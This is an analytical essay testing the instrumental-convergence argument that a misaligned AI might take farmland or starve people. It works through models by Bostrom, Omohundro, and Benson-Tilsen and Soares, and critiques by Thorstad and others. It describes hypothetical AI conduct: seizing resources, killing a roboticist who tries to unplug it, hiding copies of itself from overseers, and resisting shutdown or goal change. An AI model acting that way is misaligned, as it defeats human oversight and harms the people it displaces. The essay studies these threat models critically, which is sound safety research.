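# Would AI systems have reason to stop humans producing their own food?

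## The question and the argument in steps

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different goals would pursue them in some of the same ways, such as by staying in operation and gathering resources. Researchers use it to argue that a sufficiently capable artificial intelligence (AI) system with almost any goal that more resources could help it achieve would take the land, energy and materials that people live on. Farming needs all three, so if the argument holds, a system built to prove theorems or manufacture paperclips might have reason to stop humans producing their own food.

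Few of these researchers discuss food. Most claims about farming extend their reasoning about resources in general. This extension is fairly natural, but it needs extra premises about what resources farming uses and what an AI system would give up by leaving farms alone.

### Three ways to lose a food supply

An AI system could take the land, sunlight and water that farming needs, along with the energy that goes into machinery and fertiliser. On this "taking route", hunger would be a side effect. A wheat field contains some space, matter and free energy (energy available to do work), which the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argued in *The Superintelligent Will* could serve almost any goal, given mature technology.

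On the threat route, a system acts against humans because they might switch it off or change its goals. Bostrom covers both this motive and the resource motive in one footnote, which says that humans "might constitute potential threats; they certainly constitute physical resources." *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on the human power to override AI systems, explains the threat motive. It argues that if a goal takes time to achieve, a system that is shut down before that time is up will achieve less of it, whatever the goal is. Neither work mentions crops. Ruining harvests would be one of many ways to weaken people, and not obviously a good one.

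People could also lose their farms through ordinary business, with no one intending harm, and the literature on this market route does discuss food. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Andrew Critch and Jacob Tsimerman, 2025) describes a future in which robots gain legal rights, join the workforce in 2030 as legal persons and become the main producers and consumers of goods. In region after region, farming earns less than solar panels and other machine infrastructure would earn on the same land. Food supplies dwindle, and most of the remaining humans die of starvation or other side effects within a few years of the world abandoning agriculture. Critch and Tsimerman class this as an unintentional catastrophe, although machines in the scenario intentionally kill violent protesters as pests. They present it as a possibility that people can work to avoid. The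 scenario includes no prices or yields for checking whether panels would earn more than crops.

This argument concerns only the reasons AI systems would have. It makes the large assumption that a system could seize farmland and hold it against resistance. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) treat capability, autonomy, access to the outside world, persistence and weak human safeguards as distinct conditions for a catastrophe caused by an autonomous system. They insist that evidence for one condition does not support the whole chain of conditions.

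A system's reasons also depend partly on its abilities. Bostrom concedes that an agent without efficient technology for acquiring resources, or for turning them into something useful, may often find that expansion isn't worth the effort. Assuming that a system is very able therefore includes assuming that it can take things easily, and some of the argument's force comes from that assumption.

### Goals, expected utility and misalignment

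A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps achieve a final goal. "Wants" here means that the agent selects actions according to how well they bring the thing about, without implying any feeling. People have plenty of instrumental goals in this sense. Bostrom's example is filing a tax return, which most people have good reason to do even though nobody has an urge to.

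A final goal is open-ended if more resources can always advance it further, as with making as many paperclips as possible. It is bounded if an agent can complete it, or if its value stops rising at some point, as with making a hundred paperclips by Friday.

Most versions of the argument also assume that the agent maximises expected utility. Utility is the value that the agent gives to an outcome. To find the expected utility of an action, take each outcome it might have, multiply the outcome's utility by its probability given that action, and add up the results:

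EU(action) = Σ P(outcome | action) × U(outcome)

Suppose a system values only paperclips, at one unit of utility each. If it leaves a valley's farms alone, it will certainly make 1,000 paperclips. If it seizes the valley, it will make 5,000, unless humans respond by switching it off, and then it will make none. Seizing the valley has the higher expected utility whenever the chance of success is above one in five. In this example, the farmers matter only insofar as they affect that chance, because the utility function has no term for whether they eat.

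A system is misaligned if it has goals that its makers did not intend or that are bad for people. This is a weak condition. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026) points out in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that a system would count as misaligned even if it placed only slightly too much value on humans drinking green tea. Such a system would not threaten food production. The argument about food has to assume a misaligned system that gives human survival little or no weight compared with its other goals.

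Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. If so, a highly intelligent system would not necessarily see that starving a planet for the sake of paperclips is pointless, as many people first assume it would. He defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, which an agent can apply to counting the grains of sand on a beach as well as to curing disease. He draws some support from David Hume's view that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without a desire, but he does not rely on it. Even if some beliefs can motivate on their own, an agent might have a standing desire strong enough to override them. And if there are moral facts that would move anyone who fully grasped them, a system could be superb at planning and still lack the faculty needed to grasp them.

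Bostrom allows small exceptions to the thesis. A very simple mind may have no room for complicated goals, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis also concerns only what is possible, which matters more for the question of food. It means that we can't count on intelligence to make a system decent, but it leaves open which goals the systems people actually build will have.

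### From Minsky's machine to Bostrom's thesis

The idea is older than its name. The Alignment Forum's *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe* describes a machine whose task is to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture in mathematics, and which turns all the matter in the solar system into computing hardware, exterminating humanity in the process. The entry tentatively attributes the scenario to Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Steve Omohundro (2007) argued more generally that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", including self-protection and the acquisition of resources. He defined a drive as a tendency that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts it. The version in the 2008 conference proceedings, Omohundro (2008), opens with a chess-playing robot that, without special precautions, will resist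 being turned off and try to acquire resources "without regard for anyone else's safety". Bostrom adopted the core of this argument in 2012, but he disliked the psychological connotations of "drive" and recast the claim as one about instrumental reasons.

Most later writers quote or adapt Bostrom's statement of instrumental convergence. He writes that several instrumental values are convergent, meaning that attaining them "would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized" for many different final goals and in many circumstances. He infers that these values "are likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". He discusses five: preserving oneself, keeping one's present final goals, improving one's own intelligence, developing better technology, and acquiring resources.

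The weight rests on the word "implying". Thorstad separates what stands on either side of it, and adds a stronger claim that any argument for catastrophe requires:

- The usefulness claim (his "Goal Realization") is that resources or power would help achieve a wide range of final goals.
- The pursuit claim ("Goal Pursuit") is that a wide range of intelligent agents would therefore seek resources or power.
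- The catastrophic pursuit claim ("Catastrophic Goal Pursuit") is that they would seek them to a degree that, if successful, permanently disempowers humanity.

The usefulness claim is about goals, but the pursuit claim is about agents, which may have several goals at once. Thorstad says that money would help him do many things, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Most people seek some money, far fewer would do serious harm to get it, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. Thorstad concludes that the leading arguments, including the formal theorems about power, do not establish the catastrophic pursuit claim.

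*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) raises a related objection. It argues that accounts of convergence tend to assume a system with one overriding goal, whereas intelligence must balance many values to cope with an unpredictable world, and an agent obsessed with paperclips would never get beyond a narrow niche. This may well be right about which systems thrive, but farmers would be less protected than it suggests, because a system could balance a dozen values and have none that concerns people. Thorstad holds back at the bank because of the particular values he has, and having several would not restrain him if they were all about money.

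The catastrophic pursuit claim also fits the question about food only loosely. A system might ruin farming across one region and cause a famine without permanently disempowering humanity. People could also be permanently disempowered and still grow their own food. Sienicki and Sienicki define permanent disempowerment as the lasting loss of meaningful influence over civilisation's course, and they note that it is compatible with survival and even with material prosperity.

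### The argument, step by step

With these terms in place, the argument for the taking and threat routes runs as follows.

1. Resources serve the system's final goal. With more land, energy or materials it could achieve the goal more fully, or be surer of achieving it.
2. The goal has no point of completion, so there is always a use for more.
3. The system acts on this at human expense. It does not stop where people begin to lose by it.
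4. Human farming uses something the system wants, or humans threaten the system.
5. Nothing outweighs these reasons: no concern for people, no cost of conflict, no benefit from cooperation, no easier source of the same resources elsewhere.

If all five hold, the system has reason, on balance, to stop humans producing their own food.

Step 1 is the usefulness claim for a single system. It is the least disputed of the five steps, but Sienicki and Sienicki say only that extra resources *could* acquire instrumental value, depending on the system's objective and constraints. Researchers have built formal models of how an agent with an open-ended goal comes to take resources. The gap between the usefulness claim and the pursuit claims appears at Step 3, and Thorstad's bank robber example applies there.

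In step 4, the taking route needs steps 1 and 2 in full, because taking farmland for its sunlight makes sense only for a system that can use more sunlight. The threat route doesn't need step 2. A system that has to make exactly a hundred paperclips still fails if someone unplugs it at sixty, so it has some reason to prevent that, but far from enough reason to attack the food supply of the people who could unplug it.

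Step 5 addresses that gap, which the literature often passes over. Showing that a system has *a* reason to do something doesn't show how strong that reason is. As *The Veto Variable* concedes to critics of convergence, knowing the direction of an incentive without its magnitude isn't enough to predict what a system will do. Bostrom's own formulation contains the same condition. He imagines a system whose final goal is to calculate the decimals of pi. It would promote human welfare in situations where that was its best course, but would turn sinister when it expected to calculate more decimals by destroying the human species than by continuing to cooperate. That comparison includes what the system would gain from the land under crops, what it would lose in a fight, and what it could get more easily elsewhere. Step 5 is also very hard to prove, because it has to list everything that might outweigh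 the reason, and one overlooked item is enough to defeat it.

The market route needs none of the steps about motive. No single system has to have an open-ended goal, accept harm to people, or regard anyone as a threat. Of the steps above, the route needs only the first half of step 4, that farming must use something others want. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues (2025) observe in *Gradual Disempowerment* that consumers have money to spend mainly because they can do useful work. If AI labour replaces theirs, money by default stops going mainly to workers, and households lose their power to buy unless there is redistribution on an unprecedented scale. AI systems might then outcompete humans for land, energy and raw materials, making necessities unaffordable even as the economy produces more than ever. Every participant could behave well by its own standards, and each purchase of a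 farm could be legal. The route depends instead on economic and political conditions: land and energy must go to the highest bidder, people must have too little income to bid, and governments must fail to reserve either for growing food.

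## How an open-ended goal becomes a demand for land, energy and materials

The taking route depends on a system having its own use for what farms occupy. Omohundro argues that it would, in a 2008 paper quoted in Arbital's online encyclopaedia entry *Instrumental convergence*. He writes that all computation and physical action requires space, time, matter and free energy, and "Almost any goal can be better accomplished by having more of these resources." The argument applies to farmland because farmland contains space, matter and free energy.

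### Why almost any goal has a use for more

The claim is harder to accept for goals that, unlike making paperclips, don't look material. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) returns to his example of a chess-playing robot that values only winning as many games as possible against good players. The robot needs computers to run its algorithms, and money for chess books and tutors would help it play better, so it has reason to break into other people's machines and rob banks. It also has reason to acquire resources early, because it can then use them for longer and prevent others from taking them first. Omohundro doesn't extend the example to land, but computers take up land and run on electricity, so the same reasoning would apply to both.

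Bostrom puts more weight on technology. The value of a resource depends on what its holder can do with it. Uranium ore, for example, was of little use to a medieval farmer. With mature technology, he argues, a superintelligence could turn matter and energy into computers that let it think faster or for longer, into backup systems and perimeter defences, or into new lives, physical or simulated. Such projects could easily use up more than one planet.

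Bostrom also considers a reason to doubt this. People accumulate wealth largely for status, mates and influence, so a superintelligence with no social rivals might settle for a modest amount. He rejects this argument, partly because of the uses just listed and partly because expansion would take so few resources. Once a system can build a spacecraft that copies itself, launching one successful probe would be enough to secure a large portion of the observable universe, assuming nobody intelligent lives there. Even small benefits would then justify expanding. A system that cared only about its home planet could still use distant matter to defend the planet or to compute better ways of running it. Discounting the future wouldn't necessarily stop the expansion either, since it reduces the present value of the resources needed to launch a later probe as well as the present value of what the probe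 will gather.

This part of the argument applies poorly to farms. It concerns empty space, where the difficulty of acquiring resources is mostly engineering. Farmland is already in use, and dealing with the farmer may be much of the difficulty of taking it.

According to Arbital, a goal would call for every available joule of energy exactly when, for every plan, there is another plan that uses one more joule and has higher expected utility. Making paperclips and making diamonds both meet this condition. So does keeping a single button pressed for as long as possible, because the energy of one more star could raise the probability of success from 0.999 to 0.9999. These examples don't settle whether ordinary goals that a system can complete also behave like this. Some goals don't meet the condition. Omohundro excludes "perverse" ones such as turning oneself off, and Arbital excludes agents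 whose designers give them both a bounded task and a penalty for large effects on the world.

A system that seeks resources would not necessarily take farmland. Showing that a strategy is better than nothing doesn't show that anyone would choose it. Arbital gives the example of a $20,000 plane ticket to San Francisco, which beats staying at home but is worse than a $400 ticket. "Acquire resources" is so general that it has hardly any alternatives, but a particular method, such as mining with pickaxes or taking farmland, has many. Anyone who predicts that a system would take farmland has to explain why it would not make do with deserts, oceans and asteroids, or why it would want the farms as well.

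### Indifference in place of malice

A system could follow this reasoning without disliking people. In *AGI-08 Talk*, which covers the same argument, Omohundro (2009) says of an agent gathering resources that "you do not particularly a priori care about who you hurt". Omohundro's chess robot is prepared to kill a roboticist who keeps trying to unplug it, because nothing in its utility function counts against murder.

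Where others hold the resources, he expects systems to have reasons to get them "by trade, manipulation, theft, domination, or murder". The list includes trade, and indifference alone doesn't determine which of the five methods a system would use. That depends on each method's drawbacks and how much it would bring in.

A more recent version appears in *Instrumental Convergence*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, which accompanies the 2025 book by the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Unlike a paperclip maximiser, the superintelligence they imagine may care about ten million strange things, and happy, living, free humans would not be the best way to fulfil any of them. Some of its preferences are open-ended, and one such preference is enough to keep it seeking resources after it has satisfied all the others. This partly answers critics who say that arguments for convergence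 assume a single obsessive goal.

Yudkowsky and Soares also suggest an order of events. The system first avoids alarming anyone who could shut it down, and hides copies of itself. It builds factories and supply chains that don't depend on people, and prevents anyone from creating a rival superintelligence that it would have to share the universe with. Then it "likely wants to acquire quite a lot of resources". Throughout, it prefers plans that are quick, reliable and leave few decisions to others. The sites they picture are a solar-powered trailer in a desert and self-replicating factories on the floor of shallow seas, running on geothermal power or fusion. Neither needs farmland, so their argument gives no reason to expect farms to be an early target. It does imply that a system with no interest in people would have no reason of its own to stop before it reached the farms, but it leaves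 open whether anything else would stop it.

All of these arguments describe a system with a utility function, and Omohundro offers a reason to expect one. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, burning fuel and ending up no better off by their own standards. Others can exploit such preferences for money. He argues that a system able to redesign itself would remove these weaknesses if doing so took few enough resources, and would end up behaving like the rational agent of economics. *AI prediction case study 5*, a critique of his paper, identifies this as a key assumption. It also observes that many humans show no desire for self-improvement in Omohundro's sense, which ought to count as evidence against him. Bostrom is doubtful about a related claim. He notes that an agent with inconsistent beliefs could lose money to a clever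 bookmaker, but has little to lose if it never meets one or never bets.

I don't think the farmland argument needs perfect rationality, though.

A system with a few circular preferences could still take a field it had a use for, as long as it fairly consistently wanted more of something.

### Regions, resources and the theorems

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) turned the argument into a mathematical model in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*. They admit that their theorems are not difficult and will seem trivial to anyone who already finds Omohundro's case obvious, but the model makes the argument's assumptions explicit.

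In the model, the universe consists of separate regions, each in some state. The agent holds a pool of resources. At every time step it divides them among the regions and chooses one action in each, and the resources it sends to a region determine which actions are open to it there. An action changes the state of its region and returns some resources, perhaps more than the agent sent and perhaps fewer. Anything that opens up new actions can count as a resource, including a machine or a technique. When the agent halts, it scores the final state by adding up the regions:

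U(final state) = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

Here sᵢ is the final state of region i, and Uᵢ is the value the agent gives to that state. The agent follows the feasible plan with the highest total value. It is indifferent to a region if Uᵢ is the same whatever happens there.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a course of action in a region a "cheap lunch" if it gives back all the resources it uses and at some point yields new ones. Their first theorem covers a region the agent is indifferent to. If a cheap lunch there needs only resources that an optimal plan leaves idle, some optimal plan takes resources from the region. This is a weak result, because a plan that leaves the region alone might score just as well.

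The second theorem is stronger. If the region's resources would let the agent do better elsewhere than it ever could without them, then *every* optimal plan includes a resource-producing action in the region. A plan that draws nothing from the region can achieve elsewhere only what is possible without those resources. The region itself adds the same constant to the score under any plan, so that plan scores lower than the best plan that uses the resources.

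A third theorem covers an agent that cares a little about the state of the region. Let Δu be the most that the region's state can change the agent's utility. If using the region's resources would gain the agent more than Δu elsewhere, every optimal plan still draws resources from the region.

A "resource-producing action" can be harmless, however, such as putting a solar panel on a barn roof or perhaps buying surplus grain. Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that an agent with no preferences about a region will strip it of resources whenever doing so yields a net gain. This claim goes further than the second theorem. To get from the theorem to the claim, we have to assume that after each harmless action there is still something worth taking and a use for it.

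In their "Bit Universe" example, an agent strips a region almost completely. Each region is a row of cells marked 0, 1 or X, where X stands for disorder. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1 to gain a unit of energy, which permanently turns the cell into an X. It can also use a unit of energy to change a 0 to a 1 or a 1 to a 0. Its utility is the number of 1s, weighted by region. If the region where humans live has a weight of zero, and the other regions start with at least as many 0s as the human region has cells, every optimal plan burns all the cells in the human region or all but one.

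Giving the human region a positive weight doesn't make the agent leave it alone. The agent turns as many of the cells as it can or should into 1s and burns the others, leaving at most one 0. People who wanted some other pattern would get it only by luck. Similarly, a system that valued a valley for its plant cover might replace the wheat with leafier plants that nobody can eat.

### A field and a paperclip maker

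A small example shows what drives the result. Suppose that taking a piece of farmland costs a system 3 units of resources in period 1 and yields 1 unit in every later period. Each unit makes one paperclip, and the system cares about nothing else. By the end of period T it has gained T − 1 units and spent 3, so compared with leaving the land alone it is ahead by

(T − 1) − 3 = T − 4 paperclips.

If the AI takes over the farm, it breaks even after period 4 and is 96 paperclips ahead after period 100. If it expects to halt after period 3, it leaves the farm alone, because taking it over would leave the AI one paperclip short. The table shows how the result changes with the number of paperclips the AI gives up to take the farm and the number of periods it expects to run.

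| One-off cost of taking the land | After 3 periods | After 10 | After 100 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 units | −1 | +6 | +96 | +996 |
| 30 units | −28 | −21 | +69 | +969 |
| 150 units | −148 | −141 | −51 | +849 |

If the initial loss from taking the land were fifty times larger, the system would come out ahead from period 151 instead of period 4. Over a long enough horizon, the yields will exceed any one-time loss, so the result depends heavily on how much the system values future paperclips. If it valued each period's paperclips at less than three-quarters of the previous period's, the endless stream of yields would be worth less than the original loss of 3 units, and it would never take the land.

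Concern for the farm works the same way. Suppose the system values the valley still being farmland at the end as much as 97 paperclips. Over 100 periods it spares the valley, because taking it would gain only 96 paperclips. Over 200 periods it would gain 196, so it takes the valley. If the system instead values each period's *harvest* at one paperclip or more, the lost harvests are worth at least as much as the paperclips the land yields, so it never gains by taking the valley, however long the horizon. Benson-Tilsen and Soares score only the final state, so their model doesn't naturally represent this sort of concern unless a region's state includes a count of past harvests.

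The example doesn't fully meet the paper's definition of a cheap lunch, which has to return what it uses at every time step. Here the 3 units are gone until period 4. The paper's own illustration, solar panels, has the same problem because panels take time to generate the energy used to make them. Making each time step longer than this delay would solve the problem. So would comparing the totals directly, as above, since the agent chooses the plan with the best total anyway.

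### Which assumptions the farmland result needs

A commenter on the forum post *I was surprised that the instrumental convergence hypothesis had been proven* asks how sensitive the result is to changes in the toy model and how much we can learn from it about reality. The commenter also expects convergence to appear across a wide class of toy models. For farmland, some changes to the model make little difference to the answer and others reverse it.

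Certainty about yields matters little. The model doesn't include probabilities, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares concede that their assumptions make the agent more or less omniscient. But even if the land had only a 10% chance of producing anything, the system would expect 9.9 units over 100 periods in return for its 3 units. It matters more whether a real system, with limited computing power and imperfect methods, would find and carry out the plan at all, and they acknowledge that the model can't answer this.

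Adding up utility across regions still allows each extra paperclip to be worth less than the last. In that case, the agent would gain by taking the field as long as extra paperclips were worth something and nothing weighed against it, but a small risk or a little concern for people would be enough to stop it. The separateness of the regions is a bigger problem for a question about food. In the model, what happens in one region affects another only through the agent's resources. If the wheat fields are one region and the city that eats the wheat is another, stripping the fields can't starve the city. A system that cared about the city's people but not about wheat would therefore ruin the fields in the model, when in reality it would have an excellent reason to protect them. The model can give a sensible answer only if the farms and the people they feed are in the same region.

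The model also has only one agent. Benson-Tilsen and Soares say it can handle others only if the agent has some general way of predicting how its actions will turn out among them. Competitors could strengthen or weaken a system's reasons to expand. The first-mover advantage Omohundro describes would give a system reason to seize land before a rival did. Bostrom, however, warns that a system competing with others of similar power may not find expansion worthwhile, and that uncertainty about whether such rivals exist complicates its reasons in ways nobody fully understands.

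The system may also have alternatives to farmland. Suppose a desert plot also takes 3 units to acquire but yields 2 per period. A system that starts with only 3 units takes the desert first, has 4 units by the end of period 3, and takes the farm in period 4. It then nets 93 paperclips from the farm instead of 96, so the desert delays the farmer's loss by three periods. Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue more generally that it isn't enough to show that there is far more energy elsewhere, because the agent can take that *and* the biosphere, which they describe as rich in sunlight and biomass. They are right if the better sites run out or if the system has resources to spare. If desert like this were unlimited, every 3 units would yield more there, and the system would never take the farm. Omohundro's own "resource balance principle" supports this, since it says that a system should shift resources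 to wherever the next unit contributes most to expected utility.

The conclusion depends most on the assumption that people do nothing to stop the system. In the example, the farmers never resist, no court imposes a fine, and nobody turns the machine off. We can treat some of these responses as added costs. A one-off fine of 100 units would make taking the land unprofitable over 100 periods but not over 200. A recurring cost is a much stronger deterrent. If holding the land against its former owners takes 1 unit per period in guards and repairs, that cancels the yield, and the system has no reason to take the land over any horizon.

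The risk of losing everything is an even stronger deterrent for a system that is already doing well. Suppose it would make 1,000 paperclips if it left the farms alone and 1,096 if it took them, but none if people responded by shutting it down. Taking the land would yield more paperclips on average only if the chance of success were above 1,000/1,096, or about 91%. A 10% chance of shutdown would therefore be enough to protect the farms, even though the system does not care about the farmers.

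Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept much of this. Their model predicts that an agent will trade and cooperate as long as it gains more that way than by force. They think this protects people only while the machine is not much more powerful than humanity as a whole. Arbital also assumes a much more powerful machine when it argues that a paperclip maximiser would ignore property rights, since its comparison is with what an "initially unopposed" superintelligence could make by expanding as fast as possible. If a system is that powerful, the conclusion about farmland follows fairly easily. Otherwise, the model implies only that the system would have *a* reason to want the land, which may or may not be strong enough to act on. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, uses an abstract framework from decision theory and similarly finds at least an element of truth in the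 claim that power is a convergent instrumental goal, but concludes that the claim may be of limited use for prediction.

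## Whether goals that can be completed avoid the problem

In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, a system that takes farmland can always use one more unit of something. But many jobs need only limited resources. Making a thousand paperclips takes about a kilogram of wire, and once they are made, the system seems to have no use for a wheat field. If the goals of real systems have limits, step 2 of the argument fails, and the taking route appears to fail with it.

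A goal can have a limit of several kinds:

- A target quantity: the system wants 1,000 paperclips, and the next one is worth nothing to it.
- Utility that levels off: each extra paperclip is worth less than the last, and their total value never passes a ceiling.
- A deadline: only paperclips made by Friday count.
- Heavy discounting: a paperclip made in the next period is worth much less than one made now, and one made in the period after that is worth less again.
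- A restricted domain: only the paperclips in one warehouse count.

*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015) lists two of these limits, goals of limited scope and large discount rates, among the topics researchers should study to learn when acquiring resources is the best strategy. Some of the five limits protect farmland much more than others.

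### Being sure of a thousand paperclips

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argues that a system with a target quantity would still have a use for more resources, because it could never be quite certain that it had hit the target. It might have miscounted its paperclips, or its memory of making them might be false, and each further check would make it slightly more probable that it had succeeded. He made the same point in a footnote to his 2012 paper, where an agent whose goal is 32 paperclips tests them repeatedly and keeps acquiring resources for more tests. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading guide to the relevant chapter of the book, gives the same argument for ten paperclips, since trying to become more certain is always worth more to the agent than stopping.

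Suppose success has a utility of 1 and failure a utility of 0. Expected utility is then simply the probability of success:

EU(plan) = P(1,000 paperclips | plan)

If the system's ordinary plan has a 0.990 probability of success, and seizing some farmland for extra computers, instruments and guards would raise this to 0.999, the gain is 0.009. Bostrom is right that this is more than nothing, and a system that had no other goals and lost nothing by the seizure would seize the land. But the gain is tiny, and no amount of land could add more than 0.010, because a probability can't exceed 1.

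The system therefore has no reason to seize the land if doing so would destroy something it values at more than 0.009. If it valued the farmers' harvest one-hundredth as much as success, it would leave the land alone. It would also leave the land alone if there were more than about a 0.9% chance that people would respond by wrecking the project before the paperclips were finished. The open-ended paperclip maker in the earlier example, which stood to make 1,096 paperclips instead of 1,000, would have accepted a risk of almost 9%.

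The risk of shutdown stops working as a deterrent once the job is done, however. Switching off the system doesn't empty the box. If the seizure succeeds with probability s, and a failed attempt leaves the finished paperclips where they are, the probability of success becomes

s × 0.999 + (1 − s) × 0.990,

which is above 0.990 for any s greater than zero. A system in this position has nothing to lose by trying, unless people would retaliate by melting the paperclips. Bostrom's examples are of this kind, since his agents start their endless testing after they have apparently finished.

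The better protection is that the system has easier ways to make sure it has met its goal. Bostrom notes in a footnote that the agent keeps testing only while no alternative has higher expected utility. Instead of seizing farmland, the system could count the paperclips again. If a recount catches nine out of ten of the remaining errors and the system then makes up any shortfall, one recount raises the probability of success from 0.990 to 0.999 without using any land. The table shows how much seizing farmland could still add to that probability if later recounts are equally good.

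| Recounts already done | Probability of success | Most that farmland could add |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.999 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.9999 | 0.0001 |
| 3 | 0.99999 | 0.00001 |

After three recounts, giving the farmers' interests one ten-thousandth as much weight as success would be more than enough to protect them. If the target is *at least* 1,000 paperclips, the system could also make 1,050. If each paperclip independently has a 1% chance of being defective, the chance of ending up with fewer than 1,000 good ones is below one in a trillion. Making extras wouldn't work for a target of *exactly* 1,000, because a surplus would count as failure.

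These figures assume that each recount can catch what the last one missed. But a faulty camera or a false memory would mislead every count in the same way. At some point recounting stops helping, and the system might then want new instruments. These take resources to build, though it is hard to see why they would take a whole region's farmland. Some doubts would also remain however many instruments it built, because a system that distrusts its memory of making paperclips has similar grounds to distrust its memory of making the instruments.

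Good's theorem supports Bostrom's argument only under ideal conditions. Under the theorem, free information never has negative value for an agent that maximises expected utility, but Tarsney, who cites it, points out that information is almost never literally free. Bostrom himself notes that information has no value if it will never affect a decision, so a recount is worth something only if the system could still correct a mistake.

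In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, the philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin argues that Bostrom's case for convergence needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. He argues that accounts based on probability and on fit both fail to support the dangerous form of convergence. This objection matters less for a system that maximises expected utility, because raising the probability of success counts as an improvement for such a system by definition.

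### Ceilings, deadlines, discounts and boundaries

A system whose utility levels off has about as much reason to take farmland as one with a target quantity. Suppose n paperclips are worth n/(n + 1,000), which approaches 1 as n grows. Then 99,000 paperclips are worth 0.990 and 999,000 are worth 0.999. Farmland that let the system make the larger number instead of the smaller would gain it 0.009, the same as in the earlier example. Strictly speaking, this goal is still open-ended, because more resources always serve it a little. It would be bounded only if its value stopped rising at some point.

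A deadline deals with endless checking better than a target quantity alone. If only paperclips made by Friday count, nothing the system learns on Saturday can change the result, so it has no reason to keep checking. Land also has to yield more than it took to acquire before the deadline. The field in the earlier example, which took 3 units to acquire and yielded 1 per period from the second period on, left the system one paperclip short if it stopped after three periods. But this protection depends on land being slow to yield, and a more capable system might make up those units within hours. A system in a hurry might also prefer a level field with a road and a power line to a desert that would produce more in the end. The wording of the deadline matters too, because "keep 1,000 paperclips in stock from Friday onwards" gives the system something to protect indefinitely, while "make 1,000 paperclips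 by Friday" stops mattering on Friday.

Heavy discounting protects the field only if taking it remains difficult. A system that values each period's paperclips at 70% of the previous period's would value the field's entire future output at

0.7 + 0.7² + 0.7³ + … = 0.7/0.3 ≈ 2.33 units,

which is less than the 3 units it would spend. Bostrom's reply about discounting was that it shrinks the present cost of a later expansion along with its benefits. Applied to the field, this means that waiting doesn't change the answer by itself. If the field isn't worth taking today, it won't be worth taking in a century on the same terms. Better machinery could change those terms. Once the cost fell to 2 units, the same system would take the field.

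Discounting also weakens delayed deterrents. For this system, a fine of 10 units due in ten periods counts for only 0.28 units now. An impatient system might be more willing than a patient one to take something quickly and deal with the consequences later.

Restricting a goal to one region protects farms least when that is the goal's only limit. A system that cares only about a small region could still use outside matter to defend that region or plan for it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's theorems are about an agent taking resources from regions it is indifferent to, which here means the rest of the world. If a system cares only about a warehouse, the farm next door matters to it only as something to use. The farm would be safer if the limit covered what the system may *affect* as well as what it values.

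These limits work better together. A system that wants 1,000 paperclips by Friday has no endless use for land and no reason to keep checking after Friday that it made them. But Yudkowsky and Soares argue that one open-ended preference is enough to keep a system seeking resources, so a system with many goals would need a limit on each. The superintelligence in If Anyone Builds It also prefers reliable plans whatever its goals, a version of Bostrom's point about certainty.

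### Accepting a good enough result

The demand for certainty comes from maximising, so one response is to build a system that doesn't maximise. The economist Herbert Simon studied agents that "satisfice". *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* describes them as deliberating until they reach a solution that meets a preset "aspiration level". If that level is a 95% chance of making 1,000 paperclips, the ordinary plan passes at 99%, so the system can stop there and has no reason to seek 99.9%.

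But seizing the farmland passes the test too, and the rule doesn't determine which passing plan the system chooses. That depends on the order in which the system thinks of plans. If it starts with the least disruptive ones, the farmers are probably safe. If it picks at random among passing plans, and one in a hundred is extreme, then over a hundred separate jobs there is a 63% chance that it chooses an extreme plan at least once. The system could also meet its target by building a second system that maximises and handing it the job.

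A high aspiration level causes a different problem. At 99.5%, the ordinary plan falls short and the system has to look for a more reliable one. It might choose a recount, but the rule gives it no reason to prefer a recount to a seizure. To rule out extreme plans, designers would have to add a preference for modest ones or limit the means the system may use.

*General agents contain world models* (2025) formally defines an optimal agent as one that maximises the probability of achieving its goal. A "bounded" agent may fall short of that maximum by a set failure rate, on goals up to a certain complexity. This definition sets a minimum level of performance but doesn't limit the agent's effort, so an agent that seized a valley to complete every order would satisfy it.

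Limits on the means a system may use look more promising. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) proposes that computer scientists think of agents as pursuing goals under constraints of information, resources, authority and time. Its examples include resource budgets, decisions about when to stop, and referring problems to human supervisors. A budget that excludes farmland would rule out seizing it, however much the seizure improved the odds of achieving the goal. This works only if the system treats the budget as fixed rather than as another obstacle to the goal. The best evidence about whether it would comes from experiments on existing systems.

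### Whether a system would keep its goal

An open-ended goal threatens farms only if the AI keeps it long enough to benefit from taking the land. Bostrom argues that an agent has reason to prevent changes to its final goals, because it is more likely to achieve what it wants now if it still wants it later. He considers this in a sense more fundamental than survival, since software can copy itself and may not need any particular copy to continue. He allows that an agent might still change its goals in some cases, for example by adopting a new one so that trading partners can trust it, or by deleting a part of its utility function that will rarely matter and takes up too much storage.

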